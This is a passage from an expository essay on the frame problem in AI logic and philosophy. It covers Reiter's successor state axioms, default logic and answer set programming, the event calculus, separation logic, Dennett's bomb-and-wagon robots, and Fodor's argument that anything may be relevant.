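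However, the designer does have to change existing axioms. Adding a sentence about the pot of white paint would contradict the successor state axiom for colour, just as it contradicted the frame axiom F1. Designers avoid this by keeping a list of effect axioms and rederiving the successor state axioms whenever it changes. The logic remains monotonic, but the procedure that produces the axioms is nonmonotonic, because adding an effect to the list can remove a conclusion that followed before.

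### The assumption behind the short list

Reiter's method works only if the designer has listed every way in which a fluent can change. Soutchanski calls this the causal completeness assumption. The derivation provides no way to check it. Suppose the designer forgot that cartridges can also fall out when somebody drops the gun. R1 then implies that a loaded gun stays loaded when dropped, and a program will treat this conclusion as being as certain as any other.

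The assumption can fail in ordinary domains. Schubert's example was which objects are next to each other. Almost any movement can change this, and he thought it hard to write effect axioms that cover every change without an excessively precise geometry. Treating incomplete effect axioms as complete then leads to the conclusion that objects are still next to each other when they may not be. Schubert preferred to treat each explanation closure axiom as a fact about the domain, to be asserted only when there is reason to believe it. In a later paper, *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, he nevertheless called Reiter's mechanical derivation "elegant and useful" for cases where the effect axioms are complete.

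Schubert limited his main claims to causally insulated, predictable worlds. His 1990 paper begins with a closed room containing a man, a robot and a cat, where one can reasonably list everything that could change the colour of the doormat. He saw no uniform way to decide which agents matter and where the boundaries of a situation lie when the reasoner also knows a lot about the world outside the room.

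### The cost of computing what stays the same

A domain with a short description can still require long computations. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguished the representational frame problem, the effort of specifying non-effects, from the inferential one, the effort of computing them. These correspond to the logical and computational frame problems. Successor state axioms solve the first, but a program must still carry each fluent it needs through every intermediate situation separately. To describe the 50-fluent domain completely after a ten-step plan, it applies axioms 500 times.

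Thielscher's fluent calculus instead represents the whole state of the world as a single expression made up of the facts that hold. An action removes some facts and adds others, and the rest carry over in one step. In his example, a nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. The initial state includes the facts that both are alive and a variable z for everything else that may be true, except that z cannot include the tea being poisoned. When the aunt drinks poisoned tea, the axiom for drinking removes the fact that she is alive and keeps the rest, even though nobody knows exactly what z contains.

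Programmers had been doing something similar since STRIPS, a planning program of the early 1970s that updated only the facts an action affected. Schubert showed that this shortcut is logically sound if suitable explanation closure axioms are true. Like Reiter's derivation, it depends on the list of causes being complete.

### The frame default

Eleven years before the successor state axioms, Reiter had proposed a quite different solution, the frame default of 1980. It belongs to default logic, which adds rules of the form "from F, if G is consistent with everything concluded, derive H". Reiter wrote M for "it is consistent to assume":

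R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

Under Reiter's frame default, if x has property R in situation s, and it is consistent to assume that x still has R after action f, then x still has R. Whether a default applies depends on what the other defaults allow one to conclude, so Reiter defined acceptable sets of conclusions, called extensions. A set is an extension if applying the axioms and all the defaults whose assumptions are consistent with that set produces the same set. A theory can have more than one extension, and it entails only what belongs to all of them.

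Reiter did not test the frame default on any particular domain. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz (2015) described 1987 as a bad year for it. No software could reason with defaults, explanation closure seemed to make them unnecessary, and the Yale shooting problem had discredited the closely related idea of minimising change. Lifschitz noted that Hanks and McDermott had not tested the frame default, because their default-logic version of the problem used a rule that things are normal unless shown otherwise.

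Replacing their rule with the frame default would not have been enough if the effect of shooting had remained an ordinary implication. We can use an implication backwards, so we could still assume that Fred stays alive, infer that the gun is unloaded, and thereby block the default that would have kept it loaded.

The anomaly disappears if we write the effect of shooting as a rule of inference that works in only one direction. If the gun is loaded and fired, we can infer that Fred is dead, but we can't infer anything about the gun from his being alive. Nothing then blocks the default that the gun stays loaded during the wait, so Fred dies in the only extension. Lifschitz recounted how researchers adopted such rules because logic programming required them.

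### From Prolog to answer set programming

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, already had one-directional rules and negation as failure, which treats "not p" as established when the attempt to prove p fails. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux observed that such rules behave like Reiter's defaults. According to Lifschitz, the Prolog systems available when Reiter published his paper were therefore partial implementations of default logic, but nobody had thought to use them that way.

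Given the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", Prolog runs until it exhausts its memory, although the rules have two acceptable outcomes, one with p and one with q. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined such outcomes, called answer sets, for programs with two kinds of negation. Later researchers built answer set solvers, which find these outcomes with methods borrowed from satisfiability solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true. Representing knowledge and solving problems this way became known as answer set programming.

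In this notation, the law of inertia takes one line:

`holds(F,T1) :- next(T,T1), holds(F,T), not -holds(F,T1).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `next(T,T1)` means that time T1 follows time T. The minus sign says that something is false, while `not` says that the program has no way of deriving it. The rule therefore makes F true at T1 if it was true at T and nothing shows that it has become false. A second line, with the signs reversed, does the same for false fluents. The Yale story needs two more rules:

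`holds(loaded,T1) :- next(T,T1), occurs(load,T).`

`-holds(alive,T1) :- next(T,T1), occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T).`

If Fred is alive at the start and someone loads the gun, waits and then shoots, the program has one answer set, in which Fred is dead. To add that dropping the gun unloads it, the designer writes one more rule without changing the others. The program then stops concluding that a dropped gun is loaded. The designer still has to assume that the rules are complete, because the program treats anything it cannot show to have changed as unchanged, but omissions are easier to correct than with successor state axioms.

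By 2001, researchers at Texas Tech University and the contractor United Space Alliance had used a rule of this form in the RCS Advisor, a planning program for the Space Shuttle. It checked whether the system that manoeuvred the shuttle in space could still do so after several components had failed. In Lifschitz's view, this application and the solvers had "fully exonerated" the frame default. He helped to invent answer sets, so he is not a neutral historian, but the working programs support his view. Baral and Gelfond (2005) made a similar but narrower claim, that negation as failure gives a simple solution without unintended models "for a broad class of dynamic domains".

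### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986. It describes a single course of events along a timeline instead of the branching situations that different actions could produce. The designer states which events happen and when, which fluents each event initiates, and which it terminates. The central axiom is approximately:

Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2) → HoldsAt(f, t2)

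A fluent holds at t2 if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between has terminated ("clipped") it. Lifschitz (2012) pointed out in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem* that this rule is similar to the frame default when both are written as logic programs.

Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) develops a version of the event calculus in classical logic with circumscription. Shanahan avoided the Yale shooting problem by minimising different parts of the theory separately. He concluded from the list of events that no others happen, and from the effect axioms that events have no other effects. He added the persistence axiom only after the effects of waiting were settled, so there is no model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Loading initiates Loaded, nothing terminates it before the shot, and the shot kills Fred.

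### Indirect effects

These formalisms also have the ramification problem, the difficulty with indirect effects that Lifschitz's method of minimising causes had. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too, although the robot performs no action on it.

With successor state axioms, the designer must work out indirect effects in advance. The axiom for an object's location has to state that the object moves if somebody moves it or its container. A spoon in a cup on a tray needs a further condition, or a definition of containment that covers any number of layers. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that the designer has written all the indirect effects into the effect axioms, but notes that the method can handle them if the dependencies between fluents are not circular.

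An answer set program can derive the effect from a general rule:

`holds(at(X,L),T) :- holds(in(X,C),T), holds(at(C,L),T).`

One rule states that anything inside a container is wherever the container is, and another that an object in one place is not in any other. When the robot moves the cup to the table, the spoon is still in the cup by inertia, so it is on the table too. It is therefore no longer in the cupboard, which blocks the inertia rule for its old location. This works for any number of nested containers and for any action that moves the cup. The RCS Advisor had to derive indirect effects like these, because flipping a switch directly changed only the switch's position, and other rules about the device determined what followed. Lifschitz gave this as the reason for not using explanation closure.

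The designer still has to get the direction of causation right. If the robot lifts the spoon out of the cup, the rule above still places the spoon with the cup unless the designer adds a rule that the spoon is no longer in the cup once it is lifted out. The event calculus allows a similar rule, in which an event that initiates a container's location also initiates that location for its contents.

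### Preconditions that nobody can finish listing

The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds. In McCarthy's rowboat example, nobody can list everything that might stop the boat from crossing the river.

Reiter's precondition axioms require an "if and only if", and therefore a complete list of preconditions. In his lecture, Soutchanski gets one by ignoring all the "minor" qualifications and assuming that the preconditions in the axiom are the only ones. Circumscription and answer set programming can do somewhat better, with a default rule that rowing takes people across unless the program can show that something is wrong with the boat. But somebody still has to tell the program that a leaking boat is unusable. The default lets the program act before the list of obstacles is complete, but the program will wrongly predict success whenever the actual obstacle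 is missing.

### Several actions at once

In the basic situation calculus, actions happen one at a time and take no time. Concurrent actions cause problems for the older frame axioms because, as Schubert observed, a robot that can drop things while walking may no longer hold at the end of a walk what it held at the start. He represented simultaneous actions, such as a robot and a human starting two walks together, as one composite action and reasoned about its parts.

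In his later chapter *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, Reiter extended the calculus to actions that overlap and take time. A situation now results from a set of actions, and the successor state axioms refer to what the set contains, so they can express effects that cancel each other out. If somebody lifts only the left end of a table, the soup on it spills, but if somebody lifts the right end at the same time, it doesn't. The axiom for spilling therefore requires that the set contain one lift without the other. Preconditions for individual actions are also no longer enough, because either of two people may be able to take the last chair, but they can't both take it.

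Answer set programs and the event calculus need less adjustment, since they allow several events to occur at the same time. The designer must still write rules for combinations of events whose joint effects differ from the effects of each event alone.

In the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997), Reiter wrote that his basic solution was sufficient for extensions including concurrency, time, continuous actions and natural events such as falling objects. He called it "perhaps not completely general, perhaps not methodologically solid", and said he and his colleagues in Toronto were more interested in what they could do with it. One result was GOLOG, a language for controlling robots. A GOLOG program can contain an instruction such as "while there is a block on the table, remove one", and the interpreter uses the successor state axioms to find a sequence of actions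 that carries it out.

### Actions with uncertain outcomes

A successor state axiom determines a fluent's new value from the action and the situation before it, so it suits deterministic actions. It can still be used when we don't know everything about the situation. Suppose that dropping a cup breaks it if it is fragile, and we don't know whether it is. The axiom for "broken" then leaves open whether the cup breaks. Schubert noted that minimising abnormality or causes would instead imply that the cup does not break, and therefore that it isn't fragile, which we have no reason to believe.

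Tossing a coin is harder because no known condition decides the result. Reiter's derivation does not accept "heads or tails" as an effect axiom. The usual solution in the situation calculus is to replace the toss with two actions, one that lands heads and one that lands tails, and let chance choose between them. In answer set programming, a pair of rules like "p if not q" and "q if not p" gives one answer set for each side of the coin, and a reliable plan has to work in both. Shanahan's event calculus can release a fluent from the law of inertia, so that it may have either value after the toss.

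### The frame rule in program verification

People who prove that computer programs are correct face the frame problem too. An instruction changes a few locations in memory, and the proof must establish that the rest stay the same. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, handles this with the frame rule:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The formula {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before command C runs, C runs without a memory error and, if it finishes, Q is true afterwards. P ∗ R means that memory divides into two separate parts, with P true of one and R of the other. If C works correctly on its own part of memory, it leaves any separate part unchanged, so R stays true of that part as long as C does not assign a new value to any program variable mentioned in R.

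Suppose location x contains 3, location y contains 7, and a command stores 4 in x. A proof about x alone shows that x contains 4 afterwards. The frame rule then lets us conclude that y still contains 7, or that a million other locations are unchanged, without a separate proof for each. The rule needs P ∗ R instead of an ordinary "and" to exclude cases where two names refer to the same location. If x and y both referred to one location containing 3, storing 4 in x would change y as well.

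Here the verifier can prove the completeness that Reiter's designer has to assume, because the definition of the programming language determines everything a command can do. {P} C {Q} is provable only if P covers all the existing memory that C uses, so a proof about x alone would fail if C also altered y. The guarantee doesn't cover anything outside the language definition. On some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the next row, and no proof about the program will reveal this.

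| Formalism | What the modeller must supply | What is then deduced |
|---|---|---|
| Successor state axioms | For each fluent, every action that can change it, including indirectly; for each action, its exact preconditions | The value of any fluent after a sequence of actions, as far as the initial facts determine it |
| Fluent calculus | The facts each action adds and removes; a full or partial initial state | The whole next state in one step, with unaffected facts carried over |
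| Answer set programming | One-way rules for direct and indirect effects; inertia rules; known exceptions | One or more complete courses of events, in which fluents persist unless a rule changes them |
| Event calculus | The events and their times; what each event initiates, terminates or releases | Which fluents hold at each time |
| Separation logic | A proof that a command works on the memory it uses | That all separate memory is unchanged |

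## Dennett's robots and the problem of relevance

In each of these formalisms, a person chooses the fluents, writes the rules and asks the question, but a robot acting alone would have to work out which question to ask. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates this difficulty with a story about three robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had raised it in 1978 by asking how a creature with many beliefs can keep them "roughly faithful to the world" when it acts.

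### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, has only to fend for itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, and R1 works out that an action called PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t) will get the battery out of the room. It acts at once, and the battery is outside before the bomb explodes. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not realised that pulling the wagon out will also bring out the bomb.

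The designers build their next robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. They put it in much the same predicament. R1D1 hits on the same action, pulling the wagon out, and starts to deduce the consequences. The bomb explodes before it finishes. By then R1D1 has proved that the action will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will make more revolutions than there are wheels on the wagon.

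The designers' last robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant to its project, so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The designers find it sitting outside the room while the bomb ticks, and shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications and adding each irrelevant one it finds to the list of those it must ignore, and then the bomb goes off.

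R1 had the particular facts it needed, but it did not apply the general fact that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. Dennett traced this failure to the assumption, used in the planning program STRIPS, that an action changes only what its definition lists. He wrote that under this assumption, a plan to carry a plate of turkey to the table would leave the turkey in the kitchen, because nobody had stated that the turkey goes with the plate. A programmer can patch the definition of "bring" or "plate", but doing so creates other problems.

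R1D1 could have deduced what would happen to the bomb, given enough time, but it ran out of time because it considered implications in no useful order. One implication it considered, that the walls would keep their colour, is a non-effect of pulling the wagon. Another, that the wheels would turn more times than there are wheels, concerns a real effect. If the wagon has four wheels, each a metre in circumference, and travels five metres, the wheels make 20 revolutions in total. A robot that ignored every non-effect could therefore still run out of time deducing irrelevant truths like this one.

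R2D1's labels may all have been correct, but it had to derive each implication before it could decide to ignore it, so it did all of R1D1's work and the labeling as well. Marvin Minsky, whom Dennett quotes, had noticed the same problem in logic. If we add axioms about relevance to a deductive system, it still produces all the unwanted theorems, along with statements about how irrelevant they are. Non-monotonic rules can withdraw some conclusions, but they don't identify which of the others are worth deriving.

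### The robots with better axioms

Dennett's essay appeared two years before the Yale shooting problem and seven years before Reiter's successor state axioms, so we should ask how his robots would fare with the later methods. Let Out(x, s) mean that x is outside the room in situation s. R1 behaves as if it had this axiom:

Out(x, result(PullOut, s)) ↔ Out(x, s) ∨ x = Wagon ∨ x = Battery

After the wagon is pulled out, the things outside are those that were already there, the wagon and the battery. The axiom has the form that Reiter's method requires, but it is false, and it makes R1 certain that the bomb is still in the room. A correct axiom mentions whatever is on the wagon:

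(D1) Out(x, result(PullOut, s)) ↔ Out(x, s) ∨ x = Wagon ∨ On(x, Wagon, s)

R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon, so it can now prove that the bomb comes out too. But it will do so only if something leads it to ask about the bomb. Suppose the designers make the battery's survival the goal, treat the explosion as one more action, and add an axiom about it:

(D2) Intact(Battery, result(Explode, s)) ↔ Intact(Battery, s) ∧ ¬(Out(Battery, s) ↔ Out(Bomb, s))

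The battery survives the explosion if it was intact beforehand and the bomb was on the other side of the wall. The robot can now use regression, working back from the question of whether the battery will be intact after the robot pulls the wagon out and the bomb explodes. D2 requires the battery and the bomb to be on different sides of the wall after the pull, but D1 implies that both are outside. The plan fails, and the robot can look for a better one, such as lifting the battery off the wagon first. It never considers the colour of the walls, because colour appears in neither axiom.

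These axioms are enough for the robot to save the battery in this room, so the story does not show that a robot reasoning in logic must either overlook the bomb or keep deducing until it explodes. The robot needs no extra work to account for the walls, the door and the ceiling staying as they are. But the designers did the hardest part of its reasoning when they wrote D2, because they decided that the explosion was the danger and that the bomb's position determined whether the battery would survive.

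Two variations on the story show how much depends on that choice. In *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, Gryz (2013) first imagines that the battery is on the floor, so the robot can pick it up and leave, and it no longer matters that the bomb is on the wagon. Logic can handle this case, since a suitable axiom for carrying things would imply that the bomb stays behind. In his other variation, the temperature outside is −100°C, which would freeze the bomb and make it safe to pull the wagon out. D2 wrongly implies that the battery will be destroyed, because it has no condition about temperature. Gryz thinks it is hopeless to specify which facts are relevant in which contexts, and the frozen bomb supports him better than the battery on the floor does.

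The designers can add a condition about temperature, but each new condition gives the robot more to check before it acts, and Reiter's method still assumes that the list is complete. In the encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) called the axioms that result from this assumption "hugely and implausibly bold".

### Three questions about one wagon

In the wagon example, the logical frame problem is how to describe pulling the wagon so that it follows that the walls keep their colour, without writing an axiom about wagons and walls. A successor state axiom for the colour of the walls solves this because it lists everything that can change the colour, and pulling wagons is not on the list.

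The computational frame problem arises when the robot has to update its stored facts. Suppose it stores a million facts, and pulling the wagon changes three of them: the positions of the wagon, the battery and the bomb. If the robot takes a millisecond per fact, it needs almost 17 minutes to check them all but only three milliseconds to update those three. In a small enough world the difference doesn't matter. Dennett noted that an early version of Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could consider all its frame axioms because its surroundings had so few features to take into account.

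The relevance problem is how the robot can recognize that it should attend to the bomb. A robot with concise axioms and fast updates could have a perfectly accurate database that lists both the bomb and the battery as outside the room, and still not notice the danger.

Dennett separated this problem from ignorance by giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of the probabilities. It believes, correctly, that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. He used the example to argue that the frame problem is not the problem of induction, which concerns what our evidence entitles us to believe about the future. R1D1 already believes everything it should, but it still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others. The probabilities don't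 single out that belief, since the one about elephants is more certain. The robot could instead rank its beliefs by how much depends on them, but if it has to assess each belief in order to rank it, it will get stuck deliberating outside the room, as R2D1 did.

Dennett wrote that a "walking encyclopedia" will walk over a cliff, despite all it knows about cliffs, unless it can find the right bits of knowledge at the right times. McCarthy thought the metaphor was defective. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), his notes on a 1982 version of the essay, he pointed out that an encyclopedia with only knowledge would not even walk. It also needs a mechanism for reasoning from what it knows to what it should do, which he had proposed with the advice taker.

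This is a fair correction, but McCarthy added that no such reasoning program existed and that building one faced "poorly understood difficulties". Existing programs resembled STRIPS. When they worked, it was because someone had debugged the facts they were given, and adding more true facts could make them draw false conclusions. McCarthy believed non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow frame problem, so the difficulties he described here were separate from it. They are close to the ones that interested Dennett.

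### The sleeping dog strategy

Most programs that reason with symbols deal with the computational problem in roughly the same way. After an action, the program updates the data that represent what the action is known to change and leaves the rest alone. Drew McDermott, one of the discoverers of the Yale shooting problem, called this the "sleeping dog" strategy in a 1987 essay.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the strategy with the same robot and cup that illustrated indirect effects. Suppose the robot's database contains only five facts: the cup is in the cupboard, the teapot is on the table, the teapot is brown, the room is at 20 degrees, and it is Tuesday. When the robot takes out the cup, the program replaces the first fact with "the cup is in the robot's hand" and leaves the others alone, so all five are still true. The update would take no more work with five million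 facts, as long as the program can go directly to the one about the cup.

Now suppose that a spoon is lying in the cup, and that the database contains a sixth fact, "the spoon is in the cupboard". The program does what it did before, and the sixth fact becomes false because the spoon moves with the cup. The program doesn't look for a spoon because its goal doesn't involve one. This error is harmless until somebody needs the spoon, but R1 made the same mistake with a bomb.

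This is the ramification problem again. A rule about containers, as in answer set programming, would update the spoon's location along with the cup's, but such rules cover only the connections that the designer foresaw. If the cup was also propping up a stack of plates and the database doesn't record this, it will still list the plates as in the cupboard when they are on the floor.

The sleeping dog strategy is closely related to the law of inertia and shares an assumption with it, but the law determines what follows from a description, while the strategy determines what a program does with its data. A theorem prover can have the law of inertia among its premises and still need a long time to prove that a wall is white. Seager nevertheless treats the two as one idea, and Gryz counts default logic and circumscription as versions of the strategy.

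McDermott considered this a serious weakness of the logical approach. He expected most of the steps in a proof about the results of actions to go into showing that something was still true. McCarthy replied in *The Frame Problem Today*, a draft written in February 1987, that these proofs need not be long. Suppose a robot has carried out 1,000 actions and needs to know whether a block is still red. It could go through the actions one at a time. But if every action moved a block, and it is a theorem that any sequence of such moves affects only the locations of blocks, the robot can show in one step that the colours have not changed.

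This requires a logic that can refer to whole sets of fluents and whole sequences of actions, which McCarthy said was more than anyone had yet put into an AI program. He also considered a world where it is completely random which actions affect which fluents. A proof there may have to trace every fluent through every action, but people could not easily predict the outcome in such a world either. His reply shows that short proofs can exist, but he deliberately left aside how a program would find them.

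Short proofs and selective updates don't establish whether the list of changes is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how a robot could determine that it had revised all the beliefs its action made false. Until then, it can't safely assume that everything else is unchanged. Restricting its attention to relevant consequences doesn't help much, since relevance depends on the task. After taking a cup out of a cupboard, a robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare where the cup stood.

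### Where to stop

McDermott defended the strategy by pointing out that people make mistakes too. They often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players do. Dennett agreed, giving the example of people who plan how to get a piano upstairs, even walking through the whole operation beforehand, and then meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggested that if clever people seldom paint themselves into corners, it may be because they remember stories about fools who did and check their progress as they go, rather than because they plan so well.

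The defence succeeds against anyone who demands a guarantee that the robot has missed nothing, since no human could give one. It also justifies letting the robot stop deducing before it has finished, but it provides no way to decide where to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor made this objection to appeals to human limitations in general, arguing that they may justify some boundary on the information an agent considers but don't show how to draw it.

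Dennett's robots illustrate the objection. Suppose the designers give R1D1 one minute to think before it must act on whatever it has deduced. It considers the walls, the wheels and perhaps fifty other matters, then repeats R1's mistake and pulls the wagon out with the bomb on it. People also stop thinking early, but someone moving a piano who overlooks the tight turn on the landing does not overlook that the piano will move with the trolley underneath it. McDermott's defence explains the mistake about the landing, but not how people get the trolley right in so little time.

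Dennett argued that people must draw on a great deal of knowledge even to make a midnight snack. He would have acted differently if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise. He reasoned that something in him must therefore test for the relevant information, quickly and without his noticing. It can't do so by running hundreds or thousands of tests one after another.

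The examples are weaker evidence than he suggested. Somebody who tells you that the turkey is poisoned has already picked out the relevant fact for you. You find out that a beer glass is glued to the shelf when you try to lift it, which is a good reason for the progress checks that Dennett recommended. But nobody tells R1 about the bomb, and once it explodes, it is too late to make another plan. Remembered lore would help R1 only if it recalled the right story, and Dennett pointed out that people "must know enough to call up the right lore at the right time".

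### Cognitive wheels

Dennett thought philosophers had missed the problem because they took for granted that ideas have the effects their meanings suggest. Suppose a child is spanked each time she takes a biscuit without asking, and learns to leave them alone. A follower of Hume would say she refrains because the idea of reaching for a biscuit has become linked to the idea of pain. But that doesn't explain why the idea of pain makes her refrain rather than recite poetry or spin round on one foot. Dennett compared such explanations to saying that a stage magician only appears to saw the lady in half, which is true but doesn't tell us how he does the trick. A designer who starts with a computer that knows nothing has to build every part of the mechanism that gives ideas their effects.

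A design can work without showing how people do the same thing. Wheels are an excellent way to move about, but no mammal, bird or reptile has them, perhaps because it would be hard to pass nutrients from an axle into a living wheel. Dennett called a design in cognitive theory a "cognitive wheel" if it is "profoundly unbiological", however elegant it is as technology. He admitted that the concept was vague, and that warning people against cognitive wheels was about as useful as telling them to buy low and sell high.

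Dennett accepted that every computer model of thought has unbiological parts at some level, since nobody supposes that the brain runs the same program code. A model can still be informative if it matches the mind at some level between the code and the everyday description of the behaviour. He suspected that none of the proposals of the time for solving the frame problem did. Circumscription captures the everyday description, that people jump to conclusions when nothing seems abnormal, but he found it hard to imagine that the steps of its mechanisation had any counterpart in human reasoning. If they have none, we learn from circumscription only that people jump to conclusions, which we already knew.

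This was a suspicion rather than an argument, as Dennett conceded when he said that readers might dismiss it as autobiography. He also took seriously a defence he attributed to McCarthy, that a formal theory of common-sense reasoning can make precise what any reasoner, biological or not, has to achieve, even if it doesn't explain how brains do so. The Yale shooting problem supports this defence. The logicians' failures showed that any person or program that predicts Fred's death must somehow rule out that the gun unloaded itself.

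An engineer may need only a cognitive wheel. The flight controllers who used the RCS Advisor to plan for failures on the Space Shuttle had no reason to care whether its inertia rule resembled their own reasoning. The Shuttle's reaction control system also had a known set of switches, valves and jets, so the Advisor's programmers could decide beforehand what might matter.

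## Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant

Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to any question, so nobody could list in advance what might matter to a human mind the way programmers could for the Space Shuttle's control system. He concluded that classical computation, in which a machine manipulates sentence-like symbols according to their form, does not explain ordinary thinking. He made this case in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and added to it in a 1987 essay and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000).

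### Modules and central processes

Fodor divided the mind into modules and central processes. A module makes inferences from its own small store of information, without access to the rest of what the person knows, a property he called informational encapsulation. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, illustrated it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem to differ in length because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows that the lines are equal still sees one as longer, so at least part of the visual system has no access to that knowledge. Because its store is small, a module can search all of it quickly, and it never has to determine which of the person's other beliefs are relevant.

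Central processes, such as solving problems and deciding what to believe, have to combine what we see and hear with what we remember, whatever the subject. Fodor thought so little was known about them that he had to rely on an analogy with science, where people also reach conclusions that their evidence supports but doesn't prove. He attributed two properties to scientific confirmation and argued that everyday thinking shares them.

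Confirmation is isotropic if any established fact may turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. In Fodor's example, a fact about photosynthesis in algae might be relevant to a hypothesis in astrophysics, if somebody could find the connection. In an everyday case, the school calendar helps predict whether the 8.10 train will have free seats because half the passengers are pupils, though the two seem unrelated at first.

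Confirmation is Quinean if the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of the whole body of beliefs. Fodor named this property after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together, not one at a time. Two astrophysical theories might make the same predictions about algae and everything else anyone can think to test, yet one could be better supported because it is simpler or fits better with the rest of science. Similarly, if you can't find your keys, you might have left them at the office, or a burglar might have come in, taken only the keys and locked the door behind him. Both explanations fit what you can see, but accepting the second would require changing many more of your other beliefs.

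### The argument in full

The three works together give this argument:

1. Forming beliefs is isotropic, so any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
2. Forming beliefs is also Quinean, so it responds to properties of the whole belief system, such as simplicity.
3. A classical computation responds only to local features of the symbols it handles, such as their shape and order.
4. To take account of the whole belief system, a classical computation would have to go through all of it, which would take far too long.
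5. So classical computation does not explain how people form beliefs.

Fodor had reason to worry about time. Checking a million beliefs one at a time, at a millisecond each, takes only minutes, but comparing every pair at the same speed takes almost 16 years. Checking properties of larger groups takes even longer. A truth table can test whether a set of sentences is consistent, but for 300 basic sentences it has about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

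Fodor regarded the frame problem as the clearest example of a task with both properties. A robot that has just acted must determine which of its beliefs to reconsider, and if any of them might be affected, it seems unable to rule one out without checking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1987 essay described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. An engineer has to build in some rule for stopping, and the robots in Dennett's story stop at the wrong time, R1 too early and R1D1 too late.

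### Is everyday thinking like science?

Fodor offered little evidence for premises 1 and 2. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, commenting on Fodor's 1985 article, complained that the book's account of central processes rested on Fodor's view of the philosophy of science and the table of contents of an issue of *Scientific American*. Fodor replied that he had never meant to weigh the evidence. He called the book a "potboiler" and said most of its arguments were meant as illustrations.

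Another objection to the analogy with science is that science is a collective achievement. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, pointed out that Fodor's standard for good reasoning was what the scientific community has accomplished over millennia. One person's common sense does much less, so Pinker thought the supposed gap between human thinking and computational models might be an illusion. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels have also questioned whether the analogy is useful. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference*, a 2016 article, defends the analogy against their criticism but concludes that everyday thinking resembles scientific inference in a somewhat different way than Fodor described.

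In his commentary on Fodor, the philosopher of science Clark Glymour argued that not even scientists reason as Fodor supposed, because they appeal to a very restricted range of facts. He challenged Fodor to find a twentieth-century paper in which "someone not crazed" worried about whether astrophysics was consistent with botany. In his view, we start with general methods for forming beliefs and then learn to apply them within separate fields, which we reopen only when a contradiction appears. He thought we could detect contradictions between remote subjects such as astrophysics and evolution.

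An example of this kind occurred in the 1860s, when the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. Darwin had recently estimated that the erosion of one part of southern England had taken 300 million years. His figure was much too high for that landscape, but he was right that the Earth was far older than Thomson's estimate of the Sun's age. Thomson did not know about nuclear fusion, which keeps the Sun shining for billions of years. Facts about rocks and living things did bear on a theory about a star, as premise 1 implies. But this was a rare event, and resolving the conflict took several professions several decades, which supports Glymour's account of how scientists spend their time.

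Glymour also suggested how scientists can preserve consistency across the whole of science without surveying all of it. Theories of fundamental particles have to agree with quantum theory, and quantum theory has to agree with chemistry. If both hold, nobody needs to compare particle physics with pharmacology directly. He argued that simplicity can be treated locally as well, because a change in astrophysics can complicate botany only if it has some consequence for botany.

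Fodor agreed that it would be absurd to think scientists consider every subject whenever they test a hypothesis. Our background beliefs, he wrote, must somehow "make their presence felt without each standing up and being counted", and nobody knows how. He found Glymour's proposal interesting but asked how a scientist is supposed to know which connections between theories to check in a given case, which is the frame problem again. He thought he and Glymour had different intuitions about how deep the problem went, and that it might take a couple of hundred years to find out who was right.

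This reply changes what premise 1 means. The premise that "any belief may bear on any other" is about what can matter to a question, and the example of the train is enough to establish it. The reply treats it as a claim about what people actually consult, which would be false and which Fodor did not believe. People consult very little of what they know, and what needs explaining is why that small part so often includes what they need.

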